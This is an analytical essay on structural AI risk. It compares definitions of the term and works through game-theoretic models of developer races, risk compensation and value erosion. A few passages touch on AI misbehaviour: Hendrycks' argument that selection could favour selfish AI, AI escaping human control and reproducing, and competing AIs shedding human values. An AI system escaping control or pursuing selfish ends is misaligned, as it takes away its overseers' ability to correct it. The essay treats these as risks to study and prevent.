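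In military-economic adaptationism, "structure" means the competition itself, and the submarine-tracking system is mainly a product of it. A navy that declined to build one would fall behind, and others would copy a navy that succeeded with it. The system would change the structure only if it made competition harsher or gentler on those who hold back. The theory therefore explains more about why states accept risky AI than about how AI makes a nuclear crisis more dangerous.

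Critics object that this way of thinking understates choice. Historians who study inventions closely find false starts, rival designs and disagreements over, for example, what a bicycle should look like. Dotson (2015) notes that scholars have long recognised an antidemocratic slant in technological determinism, and examines how citizens come to believe that certain technologies are unavoidable. This belief can help make itself true, because if each developer thinks somebody else will build a dangerous system anyway, each has an excuse to build it first.

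Dafoe replies that people who want to shape history need an accurate idea of what is possible, so that they do not waste effort where the structure will resist with equal force. That is sensible advice if the resistance is that strong, but in the same interview he says that it is sometimes weaker and sometimes stronger. How much room people have therefore has to be judged case by case. Dafoe also thinks that both sides can be right at different scales, with choice more visible up close and competition more visible over long periods. Most decisions about AI involve years rather than centuries, so his theory gives only limited reason for fatalism about them.

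*The Selfish Machine* raises the same objection about AI itself. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had argued that natural selection would favour selfish AI systems. The paper replies that selection among AI systems works through people who can plan ahead and may well prefer docile, obedient systems, so even ruthless competition between companies need not produce selfish ones. The danger would be grave if AI systems escaped human control and reproduced by themselves. The reply is reasonable, but it does not remove structural risk, because the navy in the example could choose a perfectly obedient tracking system and its rival would still have good reason to fear it.

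Selection is also a poor guide to rare catastrophes. Japan and other countries could learn from Japan's humiliation, but after a large nuclear war, few states might be left to copy the policy that had turned out best.

### The meaning that fits AI risk

The questions that Zwetsloot and Dafoe want analysts to ask about a technology show fairly clearly that they need "structure" to cover actors' payoffs and information, not only anarchy. They ask whether the technology creates overlap between defensive and offensive actions, whether it produces capabilities with both good and bad uses that could easily spread, and whether it adds to uncertainty or misunderstanding. They also ask whether it creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or between a system's safety and its performance, and whether it makes competition look more like winner-take-all. The overlap between offence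 and defence is one of Jervis's variables, most of the other questions concern payoffs or information, and none concerns whether AI will end anarchy.

Structure is therefore most usefully defined as the options and incentives that come with an actor's position, which combines Jervis's payoffs with North's choice set. As the submarine example shows, a technology can change these without changing any law or the number of great powers. Waltz's anarchy and Dafoe's theory of selection are important background, but they don't identify what the AI changed. Anarchy explains why the rivals can't turn to a higher authority for protection, and selection helps explain why one of them built the system.

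Structure has to include what decision-makers believe. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that the *fear* of losing a second-strike capability would create pressure to escalate, and they ask whether a technology makes competition *appear* more like winner-take-all. Suppose the tracking system fails in most weather but the rival's admirals think it works. Their boats are safe, yet their president has almost as much reason to act early as if the system worked. This danger would not count as structural if structure included only the facts about detection. Because the danger depends on beliefs, publishing reliable test results could reduce it without altering any weapon.

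This meaning is so broad that it covers nearly every useful invention, since nearly all of them change somebody's incentives. A cheaper umbrella, for example, gives people a reason to go out in the rain. Waltz kept his list of structural features short so that he could explain a great deal with very little. Writers on AI who use the broader meaning can't explain a risk just by calling it structural. They have to say whose position changed, which choice became more attractive and why that choice could cause harm. They can do this in the submarine case, and they can also look for remedies well short of world government. For example, the threatened state could build quieter submarines, or the rivals could agree on waters where neither follows the other's submarines.

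## How do the definitions of structural AI risk differ?

Writers who agree on the meaning of structure can still disagree about which risks to call structural. Some use the word for the cause of a harm. For others, a structural risk is whatever remains after misuse and accidents, or a harm that builds up slowly. Four cases bring out the differences:

- In a crisis, a state fires its nuclear missiles first because it fears that a rival's AI has found its submarines.
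- A company releases an AI system before it has finished testing, because a competitor is about to release one. The system malfunctions and injures customers.
- Many firms replace staff with AI that works as intended, and the staff struggle to find other jobs.
- Propagandists use AI to flood the internet with false stories, and readers come to distrust accurate news as well.

### Incentives behind any risk

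In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Clarke and Whittlestone treat incentives as essential. They define structural causes as "incentives which make actors (even competent and well-intentioned ones) more likely" to do something harmful. They regard structural risk as a perspective, but they also describe two groups of risks that an analyst will notice by looking for these causes.

In the first group, "AI risks with structural causes", an AI system is involved in the harm and incentives help explain why people built or used it as they did. Examples include the Uber crash and misinformation written with language models that researchers released to build a reputation or meet publication requirements, though the misinformation is also misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone also include stories in which companies and armies gradually hand more control to AI systems because they would otherwise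 fall behind, a process that requires neither malice nor incompetence.

In the second group, "non-AI risks partly caused by AI", the immediate cause of harm need not involve AI. Examples include the weakened nuclear deterrent from 2019 and a society that responds badly to a global crisis because people no longer trust what they read online. Clarke and Whittlestone think Covid-19 may be a precedent, since people were plausibly more hesitant about vaccines and masks because they lacked information sources that both political parties found credible.

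These groups match the two questions in the 2019 article. Letting them overlap with accidents and misuse avoids pointless arguments over labels, but it excludes almost nothing. Even a propagandist responds to an incentive when AI makes lies easy to produce. One of the article's two authors later commented under it that the whole idea mostly adds a confusing abstraction, and that it is enough to remember that malice, incompetence and incentives can all cause harm, often together.

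### What misuse and accidents leave over

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) defines structural risks by exclusion, as risks that "don't quite fit under narrow definitions of accident and misuse". Its examples are joblessness, military conflict, and threats to political and social institutions.

*AI Systems of Concern* (Matteucci, Avin and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to giving a test for structural harm. If an AI system causes harm because it isn't working as intended, the harm is an accident. If the operator is using the system to harm someone, it is misuse. If neither is true but "the interaction between the system and the world results in unintended harm", the harm is structural. Its examples include unemployment and the perpetuation of existing inequalities.

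A bank's lending software could cause harm even if it works and the bank wishes nobody ill. Suppose the software predicts accurately who will repay a loan, and the bank only wants to avoid bad debts. Poor applicants are less likely to repay, so the bank turns them down, and without a loan they stay poor.

The test is easy to apply, but how many harms count as structural depends on how broadly we define accidents and misuse. Askell and colleagues count only technical failures as accidents and only direct misapplications of a system as misuse, so many harms are neither. If we counted every unintended harm as an accident, the lending case would be one, since the bank did not mean to keep anyone poor. It might also be misuse under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's broader definition, which covers unethical use in general, if the bank knew what its software was doing.

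Definitions of structural risk have particular difficulty accounting for what people knew about the harm they would cause. A reader's comment on *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* lists the degrees of fault that lawyers distinguish: intention, a known side effect, recklessness, negligence, and an accident nobody could have been expected to foresee. A factory owner who automates a production line knows that people will lose their jobs, but doesn't intend it. The same owner might not know that closing the canteen would ruin a nearby bakery. Both harms are structural under the test, even though the owner foresaw only the job losses.

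Matteucci and colleagues recognise that some operators, such as profit-maximising companies and narrowly focused bureaucracies, increase risk because they don't care enough about preventing harm. A harm can therefore be structural under their definition even when somebody is plainly to blame.

Under the remainder approach, harm that results from competition may not count as structural. Askell and colleagues mainly argue that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to spend too little on making their systems safe, secure and beneficial. Clarke and Whittlestone would call that pressure a structural cause, but Askell and colleagues use "structural risks" only for a type of harm that AI might do to society, separate from safety failures and misuse. They would presumably class the injuries from a rushed release as a safety failure, even though they regard competition as a reason such failures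 happen. They also expect responsible companies to assess a system's social impact before releasing it, which assumes that one company can do something about structural risk by itself.

### Harms that build up slowly

Shah and colleagues describe structural risks in three ways in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan. One is a version of the single-agent test. Another, in a diagram, is harm from interactions "where no single agent is at fault". The third, in their fullest discussion, adds a time scale. There, structural risks are "harms that no human or AI intends", whose causes develop so slowly that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it".

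Structural risks differ in time scale from what the plan calls mistakes. In a mistake, an AI system causes harm without knowing it will. For example, a system running a power grid might overload a transmission line and burn it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Only a short series of outputs leads to the harm, so we can treat society as roughly constant while it happens.

By contrast, one of the plan's structural examples is AI companions that distract people from more genuine relationships. A lonely person might talk to a companion every evening for years and gradually stop calling friends. The friends then stop calling too, which makes the companion more attractive. The person's surroundings have changed, and no single conversation did the damage. This difference matters for prevention. A power company can check each of the system's instructions before carrying it out,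 or introduce the system in stages, but checking the companion's messages one at a time would probably find nothing wrong.

This definition fits job losses and declining trust much better than a nuclear crisis. A president who fears losing the country's submarines may have hours or minutes to decide whether to strike, and would order the strike deliberately. The crisis might still fit the definition if its real cause is the rival's tracking network, which took years to build and gave both governments time to negotiate. But by that reasoning many mistakes would count as structural too, since a company's decision to let AI run the grid may also follow years of competition. The reasoning also fails if the danger appears suddenly, for example if a software update makes submarines detectable in data that existing sensors had already collected.

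Shah and colleagues do not apply their definition strictly. Their list of structural risks includes AI that makes deniable attacks easier and surveillance that helps dictatorships last, though attackers and dictators generally intend what they do. They discuss competitive pressure on armed forces to deploy AI despite the risks as a possible source of mistakes.

Applying the plan's three descriptions of structural risk can also give different answers about the same harm. Suppose one company makes the only AI companion on the market, and its customers slowly lose touch with their friends. Nobody intended this and there is plenty of time to act, so the harm is structural by the time scale. It is not structural by the single-agent test, because the company could prevent it by redesigning the product. Whether anyone is at fault depends on what the company knew. These differences matter little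 to the plan itself, which sets structural risks aside, but they create problems for anyone who uses the definition to count or compare risks.

### Feedback loops and sources of risk

Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, is interested in how technology and society keep changing each other. Kilian defines structural risks as the dynamics that arise from developing and deploying advanced AI within society, including "reciprocal chains of events, incentive structures, and power asymmetries". They fall into three categories:

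- *Antecedent structural causes* are social conditions that come before a danger from AI. Many software developers, for example, believe in publishing their work for anyone to use, which could give hostile states access to a powerful model.
- *Antecedent AI system causes* are AI systems that change society or the balance of power. Kilian's examples include social media algorithms that may push people towards more extreme views, and technology that weakens nuclear deterrence by exposing hidden weapons.
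- *Deleterious feedback loops* are cycles in which each change strengthens the next. Companies hurry to stay ahead of competitors, governments invest in AI for national security, and the extra money makes the companies' race more intense.

Kilian adapts the first two categories from Clarke and Whittlestone and adds the third. In one of the loops, distrust of China led the United States to restrict sales of advanced computer chips. According to Kilian, the restrictions created a black market and sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, so a policy meant to slow a rival may have intensified the competition.

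Kilian also writes that all structural risks involve feedback loops, which makes the third category hard to separate from the others. It seems to cover cases where the loop is the main danger. Identifying these cases is useful because a loop can continue after its original cause has gone. Two countries might keep building weapons out of fear of each other long after settling the border dispute that started the build-up.

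Kilian's definition is broad. He counts the use of AI to design a biological weapon as an antecedent AI system cause, although most people would call it misuse. He believes that most AI risks have structural underpinnings, and the AI researcher David Krueger holds a similar view.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) draws the boundary very differently, by separating harms from their causes. It uses the term "systemic risks" for "emergent threats no single actor intended", such as mass unemployment and the concentration of power. It lists races between developers separately as "risk amplifiers", along with accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate. Amplifiers make misuse, misalignment and systemic risks all more likely and more severe. The separation is useful because a race between two companies injures nobody until something dangerous is released or stolen.

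The loosest approach is the list of eight "structural sources of risk" in Dafoe's January 2019 talk, which runs from diffuse harms and benefits to competitive incentives. The list does not specify how many of the sources a risk must have, or whether any of them is essential. Several also contribute to ordinary misuse and accidents. For example, wide availability helps criminals, and highly technical subject matter makes faults harder to find. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a definition. Elsewhere in the talk, Dafoe lists political challenges from AI, including displaced workers, surveillance, global oligopolies and threats to strategic stability, and notes that competition worsens many of them.

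### The four cases compared

The definitions classify the four cases quite differently. Where an author does not discuss a case, the classification follows from the definition's wording.

| Definition | Crisis first strike | Rushed release | Job loss | Mass-produced misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*: incentives | Yes | Yes, and also an accident | Yes | Yes, and also misuse |
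| Askell and colleagues: remainder | Yes | No, a technical accident | Yes | The lies are misuse, but damage to institutions is structural |
| Matteucci and colleagues: remainder | Depends on the purpose of the tracking system | No, an accident | Yes | No, misuse |
| Shah and colleagues: single-agent test | Doubtful, since one leader could refuse to fire | Doubtful, since the company could wait | Yes | Yes, if there are many propagandists |
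| Shah and colleagues: intent and time scale | Poor fit, since the strike is fast and deliberate | No, probably a mistake | Yes | Only the slow loss of trust |
| Kilian: system dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dafoe: sources of risk | Yes, through uncertainty and competition | Yes, through competition | Yes, through diffuse harms | Yes, through wide availability |
| Grey and Segerie: "systemic risks" | Doubtful, since a leader orders the strike | No, the race is an amplifier | Yes | The campaign is misuse, but the loss of shared truth is systemic |

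Job loss is a structural risk under every definition. This is surprising because, of the 2019 examples, it least resembled the standing crowd at the stadium. The definitions agree mainly because job loss involves no malfunction and no malicious actor, but they do not share an explanation of how the harm comes about. Definitions that rely on intent include job loss only if a side effect that employers fully expected still counts as unintended.

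The definitions classify the rushed release differently because some sort harms by their causes and others by what went wrong at the end. People can agree that the product failed and that competition made the failure more likely, yet still label the harm differently. The label could affect what they do next. A company that records the injuries as an accident will probably ask its engineers to fix the fault, but may rush the next release just as much. A company that thinks only about competition could leave customers using a faulty product.

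Under the definition from Matteucci and colleagues, whether the first-strike case is structural depends on why the rival built its tracking system. If the rival wanted to destroy the submarines, it was using AI to cause harm, and the case looks like misuse. If it only wanted to protect itself, the case is structural. The president can't tell which is true and has the same reason to fire first either way. A definition that depends on the operator's purpose can therefore put identical crises in different categories.

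The misinformation case involves two harms. The first is the propagandists' deliberate lies, which would stop if the propagandists were stopped. The second is readers' distrust of accurate news. Some propagandists aim for this distrust, but it can arise without anyone wanting it and can continue after the campaign ends. An analyst who classifies the whole case as misuse may overlook the second harm.

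### How many risks have no clear culprit?

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2026) provides a rough measure of how often writers describe a risk without attributing it to a person or a machine. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains the catalogue, which contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. The researchers coded 1,480 of these risks by cause, based on how each document presented them.

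Of the coded risks, 38% were attributed to human decisions or actions and 42% to those of AI systems. The remaining 20%, roughly 300 risks, were coded as "other". The risks were also coded by intent, with 35% intentional, 35% unintentional, and 30% unclear.

This coding therefore attributes about a fifth of the risks to neither a human nor an AI, but the true share is probably smaller, because "other" includes descriptions too vague to identify a cause as well as harms that arise from interaction between people and AI. One vague entry mentions only that the complex tools for developing language models could bring threats. About 12% of all coded risks had both an "other" cause and an unclear intent. Only about 4% combined an "other" cause with unintentional harm, the combination closest to structural risk as a remainder. An early version of the coding scheme had a separate level for risks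 that come from the environment "without an intentional actor", but the final version does not.

The share of "other" varies widely between subjects. These are the figures for the categories closest to the four cases, along with the loss of human agency:

| Category of risk | Human | AI | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| Competitive dynamics | 65% | 10% | 25% |
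| Inequality and worse employment | 46% | 33% | 20% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence | 72% | 11% | 17% |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 23% | 36% | 41% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 26% | 24% | 50% |

These figures measure how people write about AI, not how likely each danger is. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that a second, independent round of coding would have reduced the risk of error, and that they have not tested whether outsiders would classify the risks the same way. Some of the percentages rest on very few entries, such as those for competitive dynamics, which make up about 1% of the catalogue.

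Even so, the figures show why searching for risks without a culprit would be a poor way to find structural ones. Documents mostly attribute competitive dynamics to people, reasonably, since executives and ministers decide whether to race. Clarke and Whittlestone would still call the pressure on them structural. The two information categories resemble the two harms in the misinformation case. Documents usually blame people for deliberate campaigns, but "other" is the most common cause for the decline of a shared sense of what is true.

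## How can harm follow when everyone acts sensibly?

Competent, well-meaning executives and ministers in a race can still leave everyone in it worse off. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, can show when this happens. In its terms, a technology creates structural risk when it changes people's payoffs so that, without wishing anyone harm, they end up in a Pareto-inferior equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no one can do better by changing course alone, though another outcome would leave some people better off and no one worse off. The standing crowd at the stadium is in this position, but no new technology put it there. A game between two AI developers shows how a technology can do so.

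### Two developers and one prize

Two companies are building the same kind of AI system. Each can be careful, which means testing thoroughly before release, or fast. One of them will win a prize worth V, such as the lead in a new market. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one is fast, it wins with probability p > ½.

Each fast developer has a probability d of causing a disaster, independently of the other. Careful developers never cause disasters. If a disaster happens, both developers lose L, whoever caused it, and a second disaster adds nothing to the loss. For simplicity, the winner keeps the prize even if there is a disaster.

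Against a careful rival, going fast raises a developer's chance of winning from ½ to p, which is worth (p − ½)V. It also brings a probability d of losing L. Speed therefore pays if

(p − ½)V > dL.

Against a fast rival, going fast is again worth (p − ½)V, because it lifts the chance of winning from 1 − p back to ½. But the added danger is smaller. The rival may cause a disaster anyway, so the developer's own haste matters only when the rival doesn't, which has probability 1 − d. Speed pays if

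(p − ½)V > d(1 − d)L.

With V = 100, L = 200 and d = 0.1, the right-hand sides are 20 and 18. Being fast therefore gives a developer a higher expected payoff than being careful if p is above 0.7 when its rival is careful, or above 0.68 when its rival is fast. The table gives each developer's expected payoff for three values of p.

| | p = 0.6 | p = 0.69 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 50 each | 50 each | 50 each |
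| Lone fast developer | 40 | 49 | 70 |
| Its careful rival | 20 | 11 | −10 |
| Both fast | 12 each | 12 each | 12 each |
| Equilibrium | Both careful | Both careful or both fast | Both fast |

At p = 0.6, care is *dominant*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does. At p = 0.9, speed is dominant, so both developers go fast. Each then has an even chance of the prize, which is worth 50 on average, and a 19% chance of losing 200, which lowers the expected payoff to 12. Both would prefer to be careful and get 50 each, but a developer that slows down alone gets −10. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

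At p = 0.69, the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other, as in Rousseau's stag hunt. A developer does best to be careful if it thinks its rival will probably be careful, and to go fast if it expects its rival to go fast.

Only p differs between the columns. The prize, the chance that a fast developer causes a disaster, and the companies' greed are all the same. The change in p might come from a new training method that turns each month saved on testing into a larger lead, or from customers starting to stay with the first product they try. Neither is a malfunction or a misuse, but either can raise the risk of disaster from zero to 19%.

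Writers on AI disagree about which column describes the real race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma, because each state cares about its capability relative to its rival's and loses security if it pauses alone. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is not in a state's interest once we count the dangers and the chance that it provokes the other side to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a related view, that the race is a trust dilemma in which mutual restraint is best for both. The disagreement is about payoffs, and small differences in them can decide which column applies. If p rose from 0.69 to 0.71, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

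### What one developer's restraint achieves

At p = 0.9, the two developers are under the kind of pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe. Yet one developer can cut the risk of disaster from 19% to 10% by slowing down while the other stays fast. Its own payoff then drops from 12 to −10, while its rival's rises to 70.

With ten fast developers, the risk is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, and it falls only to 61% if one slows down. The single-agent test can therefore give opposite results for developers under similar pressure, because the result depends partly on the number of developers.

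These calculations assume that nobody else reacts, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models rivals that do. In the model, three labs choose how much of their computing power to use for making AI more capable. Following a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan sets the numbers so that racing labs use half of their computing power this way and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real lab's risk.

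If one lab almost stops this research, the other two cut the share of their computing power they spend on it from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls by 18 percentage points to 57%. A rule holding all three labs to that same low level would cut the risk to 6%. One company can therefore achieve a large reduction alone, but only about a quarter of what the rule would achieve. This comparison is more useful than a yes-or-no answer to the single-agent test.

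### Degrees of safety

Real developers choose how careful to be, and their skills differ. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both features in an early and much-cited model. In it, n teams race to build the first AI, which they expect to be extremely powerful. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each team chooses its safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

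A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same level of safety and have the same chance of winning, 1/n. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, three quantities matter:

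- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
- Winning in a rival's place is worth se, since it matters who won only if the AI works.
- In the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, a disaster is now more likely by ε.

The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n. This gives s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least en, the teams take every precaution.

With full enmity and µ = 1, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity between two teams removes the risk. A high µ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting, so it has the opposite effect to a high p in the two-developer game. When µ is close to zero, teams take no precautions.

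Only the winner can cause a disaster in this model, so restraint by one team reduces the risk much less than in the two-developer game, where similar restraint nearly halved it. If two teams each chose a safety level of 0.5, and one then switched to complete safety while the other did not react, the safe team would win only one race in eight. The risk would fall from 50% to 44%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. For two teams with full enmity and µ = 2, the risk is zero if no team knows any team's capability, even its own, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risk, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to drop precautions to stay ahead.

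Secrecy looks much worse if developers can respond to each other over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continually adjust their speed while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the danger is low, the firms race. If it is high, restraint is an equilibrium and racing at full speed no longer is. In between, either is possible, as in the middle column of the table. A simplified race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) goes through the same stages as the risk to an unsafe developer grows.

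In the middle range, the firms can restrain each other, because a firm that breaks away will start a race. But if it can hide its new models for long enough, it builds up a lead before its rival notices, and restraint may collapse. Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so information helps them decide how much risk to take, while firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can also use it to detect a rival that has broken away. Whether transparency helps therefore depends largely on whether rivals still have time to respond.

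### When safer technology makes a race more dangerous

At p = 0.9, the two developers would have been safer with a more dangerous technology. If d were 0.3 instead of 0.1, neither would gain by going fast, whether its rival was fast or careful, so both would be careful and there would be no disasters. If engineers then made the technology safer, lowering d to 0.1, both developers would go fast and the risk of disaster would rise to 19%.

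This effect is called *risk compensation*. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found it in a richer model of two states competing for a decisive advantage. Each state gradually learns about a new technology. In each round it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. At the highest level of knowledge, a state can deploy safely. Enmity again measures how bad it is to lose, though losing is less bad than a disaster.

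In one of their examples, one state is ahead and enmity is fairly low. If the risk of disaster from deploying the most powerful version is below about 17%, both states always deploy it. Between 17% and 20%, the state that is behind holds back. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the other state catches up, both use the weaker version. Lowering the risk from just above 17% to just below it would therefore make the race more dangerous overall. Larger improvements can still reduce the overall risk.

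The reversal is so sharp partly because the states have only a few options. In Gan's model, labs can adjust their speed by small amounts, and faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of better safety. When every lab raises its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the labs race faster, but the risk still falls from 75% to 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety research, the risk would be 4%.

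Stafford and colleagues also found that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. They compare the states to runners: one who is hopelessly far behind gives up, and those who are level can hope to win fairly. The runner most tempted to cut across the course is behind but close enough for cheating to work. A hostile state in that position may gamble on technology it barely understands, and would take fewer risks if it caught up. But if enmity is only moderate, or the state is too weak, it waits instead of gambling, and catching up makes the race more dangerous.

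Stafford and colleagues warn against applying this result too generally, and it would be rash to conclude from it that other countries should help the weaker side. They suggest that reducing enmity may work better. In their model, higher enmity never makes the race safer.

### Competition and shared danger

One might object that competition isn't the problem. A developer that moves fast also endangers its rival, so perhaps the difficulty would disappear if every developer bore all the harm from its own disasters.

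In the two-developer game, the problem remains even if a disaster harms only the developer that causes it. At p = 0.9, going fast still gains a developer 40 and adds only 20 in expected losses. Both therefore go fast, and each ends up with 30 instead of 50. The prize is the same size however quickly they work, so anything one developer gains by speeding up comes from the other. Stafford and colleagues also find that competition can make two states take risks that leave both worse off, even when each state's accidents harm only itself.

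Gan tries to measure how much competition for the prize and disregard for the danger to others each contribute to the risk. If the prize no longer depended on speed but labs still ignored the danger to others, the risk would fall from 75% to 12%. If labs counted all the danger they created but still competed for the prize, it would fall to 33%. A common rule would reduce it to 6%. Removing the competition therefore accounts for 91% of the drop from 75% to 6% if it is done first, but only 39% if the labs already count the full danger.

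The order matters because the two causes strengthen each other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it creates needs only a third as much reward to justify the same risk. The contest's share also depends on how dangerous the technology is. Averaged over the two orders, it falls from 65% to 44% when Gan starts from a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%. Making developers pay for the damage they cause would probably help, but it would not end the race by itself.

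### What makes cooperation possible

Askell and colleagues describe a race to cut safety as a *collective action problem*, in which the companies would all be better off if they cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. Cooperating here means continuing to invest enough in safety, security and the wider effects of AI. The companies can still compete on everything else.

Let t be the probability that a company's rival will cooperate, as the company sees it. It should cooperate if

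tA + (1 − t)B > tC + (1 − t)D,

where A is its payoff if both cooperate, B if it cooperates alone, C if it alone defects, and D if both defect. The inequality leads to essentially the same conditions for cooperation that Jervis gave for states. Askell and colleagues list five: *high trust* (t is high), *shared upside* (A is high), *low exposure* (B is not too low), *low advantage* (C is low) and *shared downside* (D is low).

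At p = 0.69, trust can solve the problem. Putting the payoffs from the table into the inequality shows that a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. At p = 0.9, even complete trust is not enough, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful can earn 70 by going fast. Solving the problem then requires changing the payoffs. For example, an expected fine of more than 22 for going fast would make being careful the better choice whatever the rival does.

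Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they do not all race to cut safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of failure. These pressures may be weaker in AI. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is, much of the harm may fall on other people, and a catastrophe could cost far more than a company can pay.

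Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so one that cheats may lose its rivals' cooperation later. Some industries have built institutions on this basis. In the American nuclear industry, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects plants and shares good practice. It has a better reputation than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, possibly because a government regulator can back up the institute with sanctions.

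There may be no race if coming first isn't worth much. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that late entrants can often copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait for clearer rules. In the two-developer game, these advantages would keep p close to ½, making care the dominant strategy. Judging how strong the pressure on real AI developers has been requires evidence from outside the game.

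### Value erosion

Competitors can give up more than safety to get ahead. Dafoe uses the term *value erosion* for the general case, in which competition in a high-stakes contest pushes decision-makers to sacrifice anything people value if it hinders performance. His examples include privacy, relative equality, sustainability and decentralised technological development.

A small change to the two-developer game covers this case. Suppose there is no risk of disaster, but a developer can go fast only by collecting its customers' private data. Each developer dislikes doing this and counts it as a loss of 20. At p = 0.9, both do it anyway and get 30 each instead of 50.

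Competition erodes only some values. Carmakers advertise safety because many buyers will pay for it, so competition can make cars safer. Values are at risk when upholding them puts a competitor at a net disadvantage, and changes in technology can create or remove that disadvantage.

Claims about competitive pressure also deserve some suspicion. Dafoe cites notes that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, prepared for an appearance before Congress. If someone proposed breaking up the company, Zuckerberg planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies. This argument follows the logic of value erosion, but we would also expect it from any company that did not want to be broken up.

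Dafoe worries more about the long run. If military and economic competition continues without effective rules, whatever competes best may come to dominate, whether or not it is good for anyone. Nick Bostrom wrote about this possibility in 2004. Robin Hanson later imagined a society in which competition between AIs has removed most values that do not help them compete, and Paul Christiano has described the rise of "greedy patterns".

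A common objection is that technology and competition have been good for people so far. Dafoe replies that life did not clearly improve after the invention of farming. The gains since the Industrial Revolution may have depended on machines making human workers more productive. Countries became richer and stronger by having educated, free and cooperative citizens. If AI replaces workers more than it helps them, and governments need less support from their people, competition might stop rewarding good treatment of citizens. This reply shows only that the trend could end, because we don't know how far AI will replace human labour.

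Slow erosion gives people more time to notice the problem and agree on a response than a sudden catastrophe would. But, as Dafoe points out, it may never become urgent enough for them to act before the damage is hard to undo.

### What the game leaves out

Both developers in the privacy example would like to stop collecting the data. If the collection bothered only their customers, the developers would lose nothing by it, and the outcome would no longer be Pareto-inferior for them. Whether a case meets the formal definition of structural risk therefore depends heavily on whose losses we count.

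It also excludes job losses because employers gain from them, although every definition compared earlier counts them as structural. Compensating the losers could leave everyone better off, as Dafoe says of technologies with very wide uses, such as electricity and AI. Suppose automation makes a factory owner better off by 30 and a worker worse off by 20. If the owner paid the worker 25, both would be better off by 5. But without a rule that requires payment, the owner would rather keep all 30.

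Harm to outsiders causes a similar problem. Suppose a disaster would cost each developer only 20, because a bankrupt company has nothing more to lose, and going fast earns each an extra 5 in early sales. If both go fast, each can expect about 51, slightly more than the 50 from being careful. The developers have no dilemma and no reason to want a rule, but the public faces a 19% risk of disaster. Even counting the public, the outcome isn't Pareto-inferior, because the developers would lose by being careful instead.

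The models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh both leave out losses to the rest of society. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms took those losses into account. Askell and colleagues observe that future generations cannot penalise a company or stop it, which puts them in an even weaker position than today's public.

The definition can also include too much. In a price war, companies cut prices until they all earn less than if they had kept prices high. That is Pareto-inferior for the companies, but their customers benefit, and competition law exists partly to stop companies from agreeing not to compete on price. A better definition would cover cases where a technology leads sensible people to choose actions that do more harm overall. This would include job losses and public disasters, but someone would have to weigh one person's loss against another's gain,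 which the Pareto test avoids.

Both developers may also go fast because they are wrong about p. If p is really 0.6 but both think it is 0.9, both will go fast and get 12. Either would do better by being careful, so this is not an equilibrium of the real game. The mistake could still last a long time, because while both are fast, neither finds out how often a lone fast developer would win.

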